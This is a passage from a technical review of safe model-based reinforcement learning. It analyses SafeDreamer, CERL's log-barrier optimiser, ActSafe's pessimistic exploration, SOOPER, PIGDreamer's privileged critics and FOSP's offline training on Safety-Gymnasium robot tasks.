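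### Moving obstacles, precise pushing and crowded rooms

Huang and colleagues trained each variant five times on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and compared results after 2 million steps. They report nearly zero final cost, and a reward on PointGoal1 and PointPush1 equal to that of DreamerV3, which has no safety constraint. The variants differed mainly in reward.

On PointButton1, where obstacles move, OSRP achieved higher reward than BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues suggest that searching at every decision lets the agent respond to changes as they happen. The actor in BSRP-Lag also receives an updated latent state at each decision, so both agents have current information about the obstacles' positions. But the actor's one trained network has to produce a good response to every arrangement of obstacles, while OSRP's planner searches for a response to the current one.

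The planner that used the real simulator struggled on this task. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short horizon and lack of a cost critic, but their results count against that explanation, because OSRP has the same horizon and does not use its cost critic either. The simulator planner also sampled only 150 plans per round and had no reward critic, and either could explain why it struggled.

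BSRP-Lag outperformed the two online variants on PointPush1. The robot can move the box fastest by wedging its front into a gap in the middle of the box. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but the online variants seldom did. A random action sequence is unlikely to line the robot up precisely with the gap, and approaching the box may take more than 15 decisions. The actor can learn the manoeuvre in stages throughout training, because the reward critic gradually assigns higher values to positions near the gap.

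The online variants might have done better here if their search had included plans from the actor. The planner can add these to its random plans, and for sensor readings it adds 25 to the 500, a rate of 5%. Huang and colleagues set the rate to zero for images, so the search could not directly use any pushing skill the actor had learned.

OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP in PointGoal2, which has more obstacles than PointGoal1. This would be expected if the cost critic's estimates were based on reckless behavior after the fifteenth decision, but also if the critic accurately predicted real dangers further ahead.

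On two tasks with sensor readings, SafeDreamer also beat MBPPO-Lag, an agent that trains its policy in an ensemble of eight models. MBPPO-Lag's reward stopped rising once its cost had become fairly low. SafeDreamer's better results don't show that an ensemble is unnecessary, because the agents differ in almost every other part, and SafeDreamer had the further advantage of computing cost from reconstructed observations.

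### Racing and driving

Three further experiments took SafeDreamer out of the navigation tasks. All of them used BSRP-Lag.

| Environment | Agent | Task performance | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | BSRP-Lag | Return 763.1 | 0.04 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | Return 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | BSRP-Lag | Return 25.3 | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | Return 32.2 | 56.36 |
| MetaDrive | BSRP-Lag | Arrives in 100% of tests | 2.2 |
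| MetaDrive | PPO with a penalty in the reward | Arrives in 72% of tests | 14.1 |

In Car-Racing, the agent sees a small two-dimensional track from above. The track changes every episode, and each step in which a wheel skids incurs a cost of 1. BSRP-Lag almost eliminated skidding within 200,000 steps, and its return was only 1.5% lower than DreamerV3's. Skidding is easy to predict, though, because it depends mostly on the car's own speed and steering, and the view from above shows everything nearby.

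**FormulaOne** is a racetrack in Safety-Gymnasium that the agent sees from the driver's position. The car starts at one of seven checkpoints and has to reach a goal without touching barriers or fences. Safety reduced return more here. BSRP-Lag's return was 21% below DreamerV3's, and it took about 1.5 million steps to get close to zero cost.

**MetaDrive** simulates road traffic. The agent receives sensor readings and a camera image, and incurs a cost when it collides or leaves the road. After 4 million steps, BSRP-Lag reached its destination in all ten tests. It had learned to stop in front of dense traffic and drive on when the road cleared.

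Training and testing used the same road, with only the other vehicles in new positions, so the result is little evidence of how the car would do on unfamiliar roads. Ten tests are also few, since a car that arrives 75% of the time would pass all ten about 6% of the time. The average cost of 2.2 is slightly above the budget of 2 that Huang and colleagues use for their image tasks. OSRP, the online planner, did best with moving obstacles, so a test of it in traffic would have been informative, but they report none.

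### What changes the cost

Several ablations test what keeps SafeDreamer's cost low. The most striking one removed the image term from the world model's loss on PointGoal1. Reward still rose, but more slowly, and cost did not fall. Each image gives the model thousands of numbers to learn from, while a safe robot rarely records an unsafe step. Without the image term, the model gets little training signal for representing hazards in its latent state until the robot has hit many of them. Reward suffers less because the robot receives some reward at nearly every step for moving towards the goal.

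Similarly, enlarging the random part $z_t$ of the latent state reduced the cost further on PointGoal2. Huang and colleagues conclude from both ablations that safety depends on how well the model perceives its surroundings. A larger latent state also adds weights to the networks that take it as input, so the second ablation does not separate the effect of better perception from that of greater capacity in general.

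They also varied the cost budget, training BSRP-Lag for 8 million steps on PointGoal1 and 4 million on PointGoal2. Lower budgets brought the cost closer to zero and, on PointGoal1, tended to reduce the reward. The budget therefore still affects this agent even when its final cost is far below the nominal limit.

The last ablation gave unsafe steps extra weight in the cost head's loss. Cost seemed to fall faster with higher weights on both tasks. Huang and colleagues say the extra weight helps because it offsets the rarity of unsafe steps, and they recommend tuning it for each environment.

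Extra weight also changes what the cost head predicts once it has finished learning. If the head outputs a probability, the true probability of an unsafe step is $p$, and unsafe examples have weight $w$, the loss is lowest at

$$\hat p=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

For $p=0.001$ and $w=10$, this gives $\hat p\approx0.01$, ten times the true value. In the online planner, the weight would raise the predicted cost of a plan with 15 such decisions from 0.015 to 0.15. The lower cost passes the safety test, while the higher one fails it with either episode length. The weight therefore acts as a safety margin without requiring an estimate of uncertainty, but it only multiplies risks that the model already predicts. If the model wrongly predicts zero risk in an unexplored area, $p$ is 0 and $\hat p$ stays at 0 whatever the weight.

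## CERL and ActSafe: keeping within the budget during training

LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer all aim to finish training with a policy that meets the cost budget, and they may break the budget many times before then. A robot that learns in a real building needs every policy it tries along the way to meet the budget too. With $\pi_n$ for the policy in episode $n$ and $p^*$ for the true dynamics, the requirement is

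$$J_c(\pi_n,p^*)\le d\quad\text{for every } n .$$

Researchers call this problem safe exploration. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, by Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and Andreas Krause, divides it into three tasks. The agent has to find a set of policies that are safe under every plausible model, improve its policy within that set, and enlarge the set as it learns more. The paper's agent, CERL (Cost-Efficient Reinforcement Learning), does the first two tasks. ActSafe, by some of the same researchers, adds the third.

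CERL trains an ensemble of RSSMs, whereas LAMBDA sampled its models with SWAG. CERL keeps LAMBDA's constraint that the highest cost predicted by any model, $\bar J_c(\pi)$, must stay within the budget, but it drops LAMBDA's optimism about reward. It also replaces the augmented Lagrangian with an optimiser designed to keep the policy within the budget at every update.

### The log barrier

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed this optimiser and named it LB-SGD. It turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

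$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)+\kappa\,\ln\big(d-\bar J_c(\pi)\big).$$

The number $\kappa>0$, which the papers write as $\eta$, sets the strength of the barrier. As the cost approaches the budget, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so no finite reward can make up for reaching the limit. (The CERL paper prints a minus sign before $\kappa$. That sign is correct when minimising a loss, but when maximising return it would reward the agent for approaching the budget.)

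The gradient shows how strongly the barrier pushes back:

$$\nabla J_r-\frac{\kappa}{d-\bar J_c}\,\nabla\bar J_c .$$

The fraction acts as a Lagrange multiplier, but it depends only on the current distance to the budget, whereas an ordinary multiplier depends on past violations. The table compares the two for a budget of 25 and $\kappa=1$, with the ordinary multiplier currently at 0.20 and its step size at 0.01.

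| Cost | Distance to budget | Barrier's weight on cost | Multiplier now | Multiplier after its next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The multiplier falls in all three rows because the policy is still under budget. The barrier's weight is 20 times higher at a distance of 1 from the budget than at a distance of 20. Suppose a policy change would add 0.3 reward and 0.4 cost. At a cost of 24, this change would raise the Lagrangian objective by 0.3 − 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.22, so the Lagrangian method accepts it. The barrier term would change by $\ln 0.6\approx-0.51$, which lowers the barrier objective by 0.21, so the barrier method rejects it.

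The barrier also keeps the final policy somewhat below the budget. If an extra unit of cost would add 0.5 reward, the policy stops improving when $\kappa/(d-\bar J_c)=0.5$. With $\kappa=1$, this happens at a cost of 23. A smaller $\kappa$ lets the policy get closer to the budget of 25, but the penalty rises more abruptly near the limit, which makes optimisation harder.

### Steps that stop short of the budget

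A steep penalty alone does not keep a policy safe, because one large update could raise its cost from 20 to 30, skipping the region where the penalty is steep. LB-SGD therefore limits each update to at most half of the remaining distance to the budget. If the distance is 5, the next policy must have a distance of at least 2.5, the one after that at least 1.25, and so on.

To find a step that short, the optimiser needs two numbers. The first is $\theta$, the rate at which cost changes in the direction of the update. The second is $M$, a bound on how fast that rate itself can change. A step of length $\ell$ in the space of policy parameters can then raise the cost by at most $|\theta|\ell+\tfrac12M\ell^2$. With $\alpha$ for the distance to the budget, Usmanova and colleagues show that this increase is at most $\alpha/2$ whenever

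$$\ell\le\frac{\alpha}{2|\theta|+\sqrt{\alpha M}} .$$

For $\alpha=5$, $\theta=2$ and $M=0.2$, the longest permitted step is 5/(4 + 1) = 1. This step can raise the cost by at most 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, which leaves a distance of at least 2.9. At $\alpha=1$, the longest permitted step is about 0.22.

The optimiser has only noisy estimates of $\alpha$ and $\theta$, so it uses a low estimate for the distance and a high one for the slope. Noise matters most near the budget, because the barrier divides by the distance. An error of 0.5 hardly matters at a distance of 20, but at a distance of 1 it can put the barrier's weight anywhere from 0.67 to 2. An estimated distance could even be zero or negative, where the logarithm is undefined, so in practice Usmanova and colleagues replace any estimate below a small positive number with that number.

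Averaging reduces the noise but takes many measurements. In the general case, the number required in the paper's analysis grows as $1/\varepsilon^7$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The known lower bound for comparable problems without a safety requirement is $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the permitted error multiplies the first figure by 128 and the second by 16.

CERL estimates the distance to the budget using its world models, whereas Safe SLAC measures cost in real episodes, so CERL's barrier can only keep the predicted cost within the budget. If every model predicts a cost of 15 and the real cost is 30, the barrier's weight is only 0.1 while the robot exceeds the budget. More data may correct the models, but the optimiser does not detect the violation. The pessimistic estimate therefore matters more than it would for an agent that corrects its multiplier from real episodes.

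### The safe starting policy

LB-SGD can keep a safe policy within the budget, but its theory doesn't show how to fix an unsafe one. Usmanova and colleagues assume a known starting point strictly within the budget, known bounds on how quickly reward and cost can change, and noise that rarely takes extreme values. Without the first assumption, even the first policy the robot runs could exceed the budget.

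They tested the optimiser with images by putting it into LAMBDA, whose policy has about 588,400 parameters. To get a safe start, they first trained the agent on an easier Safety Gym task with a large goal area, then shrank the goal and continued training. They repeated this with five seeds for each of the three robots, Point, Car and Doggo.

The first-stage policy stayed safe when it was moved to the harder task without further training, but it earned less reward. The task change alone therefore did not cause violations, so any in the second stage came from further learning. With the augmented Lagrangian, cost rose rapidly for all three robots as soon as the goal shrank, and the multiplier had to be learned again. LB-SGD kept the agent within the budget throughout the second stage, but its final return was slightly lower.

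This experiment changes only the optimiser, so it is good evidence that the barrier helps once the agent has a safe policy. The barrier does not make the first stage safe. Usmanova and colleagues also acknowledge that the world model's errors bias the cost estimates, which violates an assumption behind their guarantee.

### CERL against LAMBDA and CPO

As, Sukhija and Krause tested CERL from images on three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot and added obstacles. They used five seeds, 5 million steps and the usual cost budget of 25. After each training epoch, they froze the policy and averaged its cost over ten episodes.

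CERL was the only agent that stayed within the budget throughout training. LAMBDA and CPO needed roughly 1.5 million steps, or 30% of the run, to get within it. LAMBDA finished with a slightly higher return than CERL on the goal-reaching task, and both image-based agents beat CPO by the end.

CERL differs from LAMBDA in its ensemble, its optimiser and its treatment of reward, so comparing the two does not show which change kept CERL safe. As, Sukhija and Krause believe the optimiser was crucial. The shrinking-goal experiment supports this view, because LAMBDA stayed within the budget when given only the new optimiser.

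*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* lists safe initialisation among the assumptions that are hard to check in practice, and its account of the experiments does not describe how CERL obtained a safe starting policy.

### ActSafe: exploring where the models disagree

Pessimism can stop an agent from learning that a place is safe. Suppose the best route to a goal runs through a corridor the robot has never entered. Some of its models predict collisions there, so the highest predicted cost is over budget and the robot stays out. Without data from the corridor, the models' predictions still differ, and the route stays ruled out even if the corridor is empty.

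The robot can escape this trap by visiting places near the corridor that it already knows to be safe enough. Data from those places may bring the models' predictions for the corridor closer together. If the highest predicted cost falls below the budget, the robot can enter the corridor. An agent that only seeks reward has no reason to visit the nearby places unless they are themselves rewarding.

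*ActSafe* gives the agent a reason. In a first phase, the agent ignores the task's reward and maximises the uncertainty it meets along its path:

$$\max_\pi\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,p)\le d .$$

Here $\sigma(s,a)$ measures how much the models disagree about the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to the second phase and maximises the task's reward under the same constraint.

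Disagreement between models is a better exploration signal than prediction error. An agent that seeks out prediction errors will keep returning to a doorway that is blocked at random, but a disagreement bonus disappears there once the models agree on the odds. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines similar components in a driving agent, but uses prediction error as its "curiosity" signal. Its "fear" signal is the cost predicted by an ensemble plus a measure of the ensemble's uncertainty.

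### How the image version computes a pessimistic cost

The image version of ActSafe trains an ensemble of RSSMs and treats its members as samples from the posterior distribution over models given the data.

1. Every member of the ensemble predicts the next latent state from the current latent state and action.
2. The variance of these predictions gives $\sigma^2$.
3. The rollout continues from one of the predictions, which the agent picks at random.
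4. The agent adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted cost of the step.

The total is the pessimistic cost estimate,

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_p\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big],$$

and LB-SGD keeps it under the budget. The parameter $\lambda_p$ sets the degree of pessimism. For a large enough $\lambda_p$, theory guarantees that the estimate is at least as high as the true cost, but in the experiments the researchers tuned it like any other setting.

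The same disagreement therefore earns a bonus in the exploration phase and uses up part of the cost budget. In an invented example that ignores discounting and the barrier, an episode has 500 decisions, the budget is 25 and $\lambda_p=0.5$. The predicted cost is 0.01 per decision everywhere. In the explored part of a room the disagreement is 0.02, so each decision counts as 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02. A whole episode there counts as 10. In the unexplored part the disagreement is 0.2, so each decision counts as 0.11. The robot can make about 166 decisions there and stay within the budget if it spends the rest of the episode in the explored part. Once new data has halved the disagreement in the unexplored part, each decision there counts as 0.06 and the robot can make 375. The agent's safe region grows because its models have improved, even though the predicted cost has not changed.

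LAMBDA and CERL compare the costs that different models predict. ActSafe's penalty compares predicted latent states, so it also rises when the predictions differ in harmless ways, such as in the appearance of a distant wall. It can also stay low when the difference matters, because a small difference in the latent state may separate a collision from a near miss. The right $\lambda_p$ therefore depends on how the model encodes the world.

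*ActSafe* does not specify whether the ensemble's predictions in step 1 are averages or random draws. If they are averages, $\sigma$ measures only disagreement between models. If they are random draws, $\sigma$ also includes aleatoric uncertainty, and the doorway would attract the agent after all.

### The guarantee and the image version

The theoretical version of ActSafe has a proof that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the budget. After a finite number of episodes, the agent also finds a policy close to the best one reachable by expanding its initial safe set. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and starts with at least one safe policy. It also assumes Gaussian noise, cost and dynamics that change smoothly, and dynamics regular enough to model with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a calibrated uncertainty for each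 input.

The image version does not meet these conditions. Camera images don't show the full state, and nothing guarantees that an ensemble of RSSMs is calibrated. An indicator cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, which violates the smoothness condition. The theory is also little help in estimating training time in practice, because its bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length, a factor of $10^{18}$ for 1,000 steps.

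As, Sukhija and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe closer to the theory, with Gaussian processes as models, on two small control problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. A variant that planned with the average model and ignored its uncertainty broke the constraints, as did OPAX, an exploration method without a safety constraint. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward. This experiment removes only the pessimism, so it gives clearer evidence for the value of uncertainty estimates than LAMBDA's ablation does, but the agents did not learn from images.

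### Violations in the image experiments

As, Sukhija and colleagues replaced the safe starting policy with a warm-up when training from images. Each agent first collected 200,000 steps of data, about 200 episodes, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. The researchers reason that a robot could gather such data under supervision, and that a network with random weights cannot be expected to act safely. The warm-up is 4% of a 5-million-step run, and all the baselines received it too.

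The main experiment used the Point robot in Safety Gym with ten seeds and a budget of 25. The baselines were LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag, the SafeDreamer variant that trains an actor with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Agent | Violations after the warm-up | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Far fewer than the baselines on all tasks | Slightly below LAMBDA |
| LAMBDA | Much higher costs than ActSafe | Highest |
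| BSRP-Lag | Generally worse than ActSafe and LAMBDA | Generally below both |

CPO also violated the constraint much more than ActSafe. With the four-legged Doggo robot, ActSafe again stayed safe during learning, and its return was moderately lower than LAMBDA's. It was safer than CPO and achieved a higher return than both CPO and BSRP-Lag. The researchers left out Doggo's box-pushing task because every baseline failed it.

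BSRP-Lag's poor result is surprising because Huang and colleagues reported near-zero costs, but the setting was different. The budget was 25 instead of 2, and As, Sukhija and colleagues fixed the ratio of training updates to environment steps for all the world-model agents. They did not test SafeDreamer's online planners, which might have behaved better early in training because they check each plan for safety before the robot acts.

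For ActSafe, "safe during learning" also refers only to an average cost, measured over 50 test episodes after each epoch, compared with ten for CERL. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is about 9.5 for ten episodes and 4.2 for 50. The larger sample makes the claim more reliable, but single episodes may still have gone far over the budget of 25. The claim also excludes collisions during the warm-up.

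An ablation replaced LB-SGD with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian and kept the rest of ActSafe, including the warm-up. This version exceeded the budget during training, while the full agent stayed within it with slightly lower return. This result and the shrinking-goal experiment are fairly strong evidence that the barrier accounts for much of the improvement over LAMBDA.

The clearest test of pessimism with images imitated the move from a simulator to a real robot. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of the goal-reaching task, then continued in another with different motor gearing or floor damping. Without LB-SGD and pessimism, it did not always stay safe after the change. Pessimism sometimes reduced the return. Both environments were simulations, so the result does not show how the agent would cope with a real robot's cameras and motors.

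The researchers also had a simulated humanoid walk through a field of poles, using a third-person camera and a ready-made controller for its steps. ActSafe hit far fewer poles than OPAX and performed about as well on the task. Since OPAX does not try to avoid hitting them, the comparison mostly shows that ActSafe runs on a more complex body.

### What directed exploration adds

As, Sukhija and colleagues tested whether the exploration phase is worthwhile on three Safety Gym tasks, which they made harder by removing most of the intermediate rewards. In the original button task, for example, the robot earns reward for every bit of progress towards the button, but in the sparse version it earns nothing until it is almost touching the button.

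ActSafe did much better on all three tasks than a greedy variant that collects data by pursuing this sparse reward from the start. The greedy agent seldom comes across any reward, so it has little to pursue. ActSafe violated the constraint only once, while learning to reach goals.

In a second test, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it while staying near the centre of its track. The agent received reward only when the pole was upright and the cart centred, and large actions carried a penalty. The budget was 100 per 1,000-step episode.

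| Variant | How it collects data at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Seeks disagreement within the pessimistic constraint | Best policy |
| Optimistic | Seeks reward plus a bonus for disagreement | Useful policy, but worse than ActSafe's |
| Greedy | Seeks reward only | No useful policy |
| Uniform | Takes random actions | No useful policy |

The uniform variant explored unsafely and still did not learn a good model, because random pushes rarely swing a pole upright. Collecting varied data is therefore not enough. The optimistic variant's success suggests that a bonus for disagreement matters more than a separate phase without reward, although that phase also helped.

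The safety constraint made exploration faster on this task. OPAX, which is also allowed to explore unsafe states, had not learned the dynamics well enough after the 1 million exploration steps that ActSafe used, but it found an optimal policy after 1.25 million. ActSafe had a smaller region to explore, and the reward lay inside it. On a task where the reward lies beyond a region that looks dangerous, the constraint could slow the agent down.

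### A safe policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by As, Krause and others, criticizes ActSafe because it may earn very little reward during its exploration phase, which matters if the robot is supposed to be useful while it learns. The paper introduces SOOPER, an agent that pursues reward and information together. CERL and ActSafe need a safe starting policy in theory and then move away from it, while SOOPER keeps a cautious policy, called the prior, available at all times. The prior can come from recorded data or an imperfect simulator.

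Before each action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far in the episode and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then hands control to the prior. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes over. Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 15. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 8 brings the total to 23 and is allowed. One with a future cost of 12 would bring it to 27, so the robot follows the prior instead. (The actual rule discounts these costs.)

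During training in the world model, an imagined rollout ends wherever the prior would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior when it can safely earn more by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the resulting problem without a multiplier or a barrier.

Wendl, As and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, given a safe prior, calibrated models and a fully observed state. The guarantee therefore does not cover an agent that has to infer the state from camera images. They report that SOOPER was safer and achieved higher reward than other safe exploration methods on Safety Gym and a second benchmark. They also ran it on a physical robot, which goes further than the experiments in the CERL and ActSafe papers.

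## PIGDreamer, FOSP, VLM-SAFE and SafeDojo: better information about cost

CERL and ActSafe use an ensemble to find where their predictions are unreliable and make the robot cautious there. Four other agents aim to improve the predictions by changing what the world model learns from. *PIGDreamer* uses the simulator's true state during training. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) trains the model on recorded data before the robot acts for itself. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds safety scores from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm's policy inside a video generator and uses a separate network to predict collisions.

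| Agent | What it learns from | Source of the cost labels | What limits cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGDreamer | Its own episodes and the simulator's true state | Simulator | Augmented Lagrangian, budget of 2 |
| FOSP | Recorded episodes, then its own | Simulator, or a person in the robot experiment | Augmented Lagrangian with a target of zero |
| VLM-SAFE | Recorded drives only | Simulator, plus a language-model score for each scene | Augmented Lagrangian, limit of 10 |
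| SafeDojo | Recorded simulator episodes, then imagined ones | Collisions in the simulator | Lagrange multiplier on predicted contact |

None of these papers describes an ensemble or a distribution over the model's weights, so the agents have no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### PIGDreamer: a critic that sees more than the actor

A simulator stores the exact position of every hazard, including those the camera can't see. Privileged information is information that the agent can use in training but not after deployment. For a quadrotor task, PIGDreamer's privileged information includes the relative positions of the hazards and the goal, and the robot's velocity, orientation and last three actions.

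One way to use full access to the state is distillation. A teacher policy learns with that access, and a student with only a camera learns to imitate it. But the teacher's actions may depend on facts the student cannot see. For example, the teacher may drive past a box at full speed when the way behind it is clear, and the student copies the speed without knowing whether the way is clear. PIGDreamer reports an average cost of 12.37 for distillation on PointPush1, compared with 1.15 for its own method.

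PIGDreamer instead gives the privileged information to parts of the agent that only training needs, including the critics. The researchers justify this with a formal setting they call the asymmetric constrained partially observable Markov decision process. An agent that cannot see the true state $s$ has a belief $b(s)$, the probability of each state given the images and actions so far. In the asymmetric setting, the critic learns a value for each true state and then averages over the belief:

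$$V_{\text{asym}}(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,V^*(s),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

In the ordinary setting, the critic has to learn the value of the belief itself:

$$V_{\text{sym}}(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_z \Pr(z\mid b,a)\,V_{\text{sym}}(b^{a,z})\Big],$$

where $z$ is the next observation and $b^{a,z}$ the updated belief. This function is much more complicated. An exact description is made of linear pieces, and their number can grow from $n$ to about $|A|\,n^{|Z|}$ in one step, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|Z|$ the number of possible observations. With 5 actions and 3 observations, 10 pieces can become 5,000. The asymmetric critic needs only one number per state.

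PIGDreamer also proves that $V_{\text{asym}}(b)\ge V_{\text{sym}}(b)$ for every belief $b$. It concludes that privileged information yields better policies and that agents without it underestimate future cost, but neither conclusion follows from the inequality.

Suppose a goal worth 1 is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and the robot may open only one. An agent that sees the true state always earns 1, so $V_{\text{asym}}=1$. A robot that has only its belief earns 0.5 on average, even if its critic had access to the true state during training. $V_{\text{asym}}$ is therefore an upper limit that a robot with only a camera may be unable to reach.

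Now suppose one door hides a hazard that costs 1. The formula takes the maximum over actions, so replacing $R$ with cost makes it describe an agent that looks for the hazard. The asymmetric estimate is then 1 and the other is 0.5, which gives the claimed underestimate. For an agent that avoids cost, the maximum becomes a minimum, and the asymmetric estimate is the lower one, at 0 compared with 0.5.

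The real critics learn TD($\lambda$) estimates for the current actor from both the camera image and the privileged state, so they compute neither quantity. Such a critic can predict a cost of 1 when the actor is heading for the hazard and 0 when it is heading for the other door. Its predictions average 0.5, the same as an accurate critic would give without the privileged state. Its advantage is that its training targets are less noisy, which is a smaller benefit than the theorem suggests.

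### Two world models and an alignment loss

PIGDreamer trains two world models based on DreamerV3. One encodes the images into a latent state $s^-$, and the other encodes the privileged information into a latent state $s^+$. During training the agent also computes an oracle latent $s^*$, which uses the image and the privileged information together. The decoder has to reconstruct both from $s^*$. A further loss pulls the image-based latent and the oracle latent towards each other:

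$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big[s^*\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(s^-)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(s^*)\,\|\,s^-\big],$$

where each symbol stands for the distribution of that latent. The term with weight $\beta$ trains the image-based model to infer what the oracle knows. The term with weight $\alpha$ discourages the oracle from encoding things that the images cannot reveal.

Suppose the camera saw a hazard twenty steps ago and a box now hides it. The oracle latent still contains the hazard's position, so the alignment loss penalises the image-based latent for losing it. The penalty applies at every recorded step, even if the robot never comes near the hazard. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer have no loss that directly rewards remembering the hazard. If the camera never saw the hazard, the image-based latent can at best spread its probability over the possible positions.

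An earlier agent, Informed-Dreamer, trains the image-based latent to reconstruct the privileged information directly. PIGDreamer argues that alignment is more robust when the images can't account for much of the privileged information.

Imagined rollouts run both models side by side, a procedure the researchers call twisted imagination.

1. Start from the image-based and privileged latents of a recorded moment.
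2. The actor picks an action from the image-based latent alone.
3. Both models predict their next latent state for that action.
4. The reward and cost heads, which also use privileged information, make their predictions.
5. After 15 steps, the critics estimate what lies beyond, using both latents.

The models share a starting point and a sequence of actions, but each draws its own random latent. A moving obstacle could therefore go left in one model and right in the other, and the actor could receive a penalty for a collision that isn't reflected in its own latent. The researchers compared twisted imagination with a heavier procedure called nested latent imagination on three tasks. Twisted imagination earned more reward on two of them and had a lower cost on two.

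The actor maximises reward minus the augmented Lagrangian penalty on predicted cost, as in LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag. After training, the robot needs only the image-based model and the actor. PIGDreamer has two world models, but they are not an ensemble because they receive different inputs and the agent never compares their predictions.

### What the privileged state improved

PIGDreamer reports results on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 64×64 images and three training runs per task. The baselines were SafeDreamer, LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, plus Lagrangian-constrained versions of three agents that, like PIGDreamer, use privileged information: distillation, Informed-Dreamer and Scaffolder. Scaffolder gives privileged information to its critics and its reward and cost heads, and adds a privileged actor for exploration.

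The PIGDreamer paper reports that its agent earned the most reward overall, with near-zero cost. LAMBDA matched its reward but exceeded the cost budget. However, the paper gives two sets of results for the finished agent, and they differ on how safe it is.

| Task | Reward and cost in the comparison with agents without a world model | Reward and cost in the comparison with distillation |
|---|---|---|
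| CarGoal1 | 14.5 and 4.2 | 17.37 and 0.93 |
| PointButton1 | 9.6 and 12.5 | 5.97 and 2.01 |
| PointPush1 | 15.6 and 0.4 | 17.10 and 1.15 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 18.2 and 6.8 | 10.99 and 1.17 |

The left-hand figures exceed the budget of 2 on three of the four tasks, while the right-hand figures are all at or below about 2. The paper does not explain the difference, so the claim of near-zero cost is uncertain.

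PointPush1 is the exception, with high reward and low cost in both sets. LAMBDA failed this task because the box hid the goal. If the privileged information there includes the goal's position, as it does for the quadrotor, the alignment loss trains the model to retain that position.

The researchers also used three tasks from a second benchmark, Guard, two with a legged "ant" robot and one with a humanoid.

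| Agent | Average reward | Average cost | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 4.52 | 4.24 | 15.0 |
| Distillation | 1.08 | 11.87 | 21.5 |
| Informed-Dreamer | 3.27 | 4.43 | 16.5 |
| Scaffolder | 3.38 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 | 19.1 |

PIGDreamer's reward was 136% higher than SafeDreamer's, and it took 28% longer to train. Its safety cost was slightly higher, so the privileged state improved performance here but left safety about the same. Almost two thirds of the gain in reward came from one of the ant tasks. The other three agents with privileged information earned less reward than SafeDreamer, which had none.

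In an ablation on Safety-Gymnasium, a version without the alignment loss but with the other privileged parts was only marginally better than one without any privileged information. The formal argument is about critics, but in the experiments most of the improvement came from the image-based latent.

On PointButton1, a task with moving obstacles, PIGDreamer did not beat SafeDreamer. An agent that kept its privileged information during testing did no better, so missing information probably did not hold the agents back on this task.

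### FOSP: learning from recordings before acting

PIGDreamer still learns by trial and error, and its early collisions are harmless only because they happen in a simulator. FOSP reduces the trial and error by first training a SafeDreamer-style world model and policy on recorded episodes (offline training). It then continues to learn from the robot's own experience.

In offline training, no real outcome corrects the policy when it shifts towards an action that the critic overrates. FOSP therefore trains its policy offline by imitating recorded actions, and gives more weight to some than to others. The weight is

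$$w=u\,e^{\beta_1A^r}+(1-u)\,e^{-\beta_2A^c}.$$

The advantage $A^r$ is how much more future reward the action brings than the policy's average in that state, and $A^c$ is the same for cost. The number $u$ is the estimated probability that the policy will avoid violations from that state on. Here are the weights for two invented actions with $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$.

| Recorded action | $A^r$ | $A^c$ | Weight if $u=0.9$ | Weight if $u=0.1$ |
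|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut past the hazard | 1 | 2 | 2.46 | 0.39 |
| Go around it | −0.5 | −1 | 0.82 | 2.51 |

The policy imitates the action with more reward where it is probably safe, and the action with less cost where a violation is likely. An augmented Lagrangian penalty, scaled by $u$, also pushes the predicted future cost towards zero. The probability $u$ is calculated as if the model's predictions were correct, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

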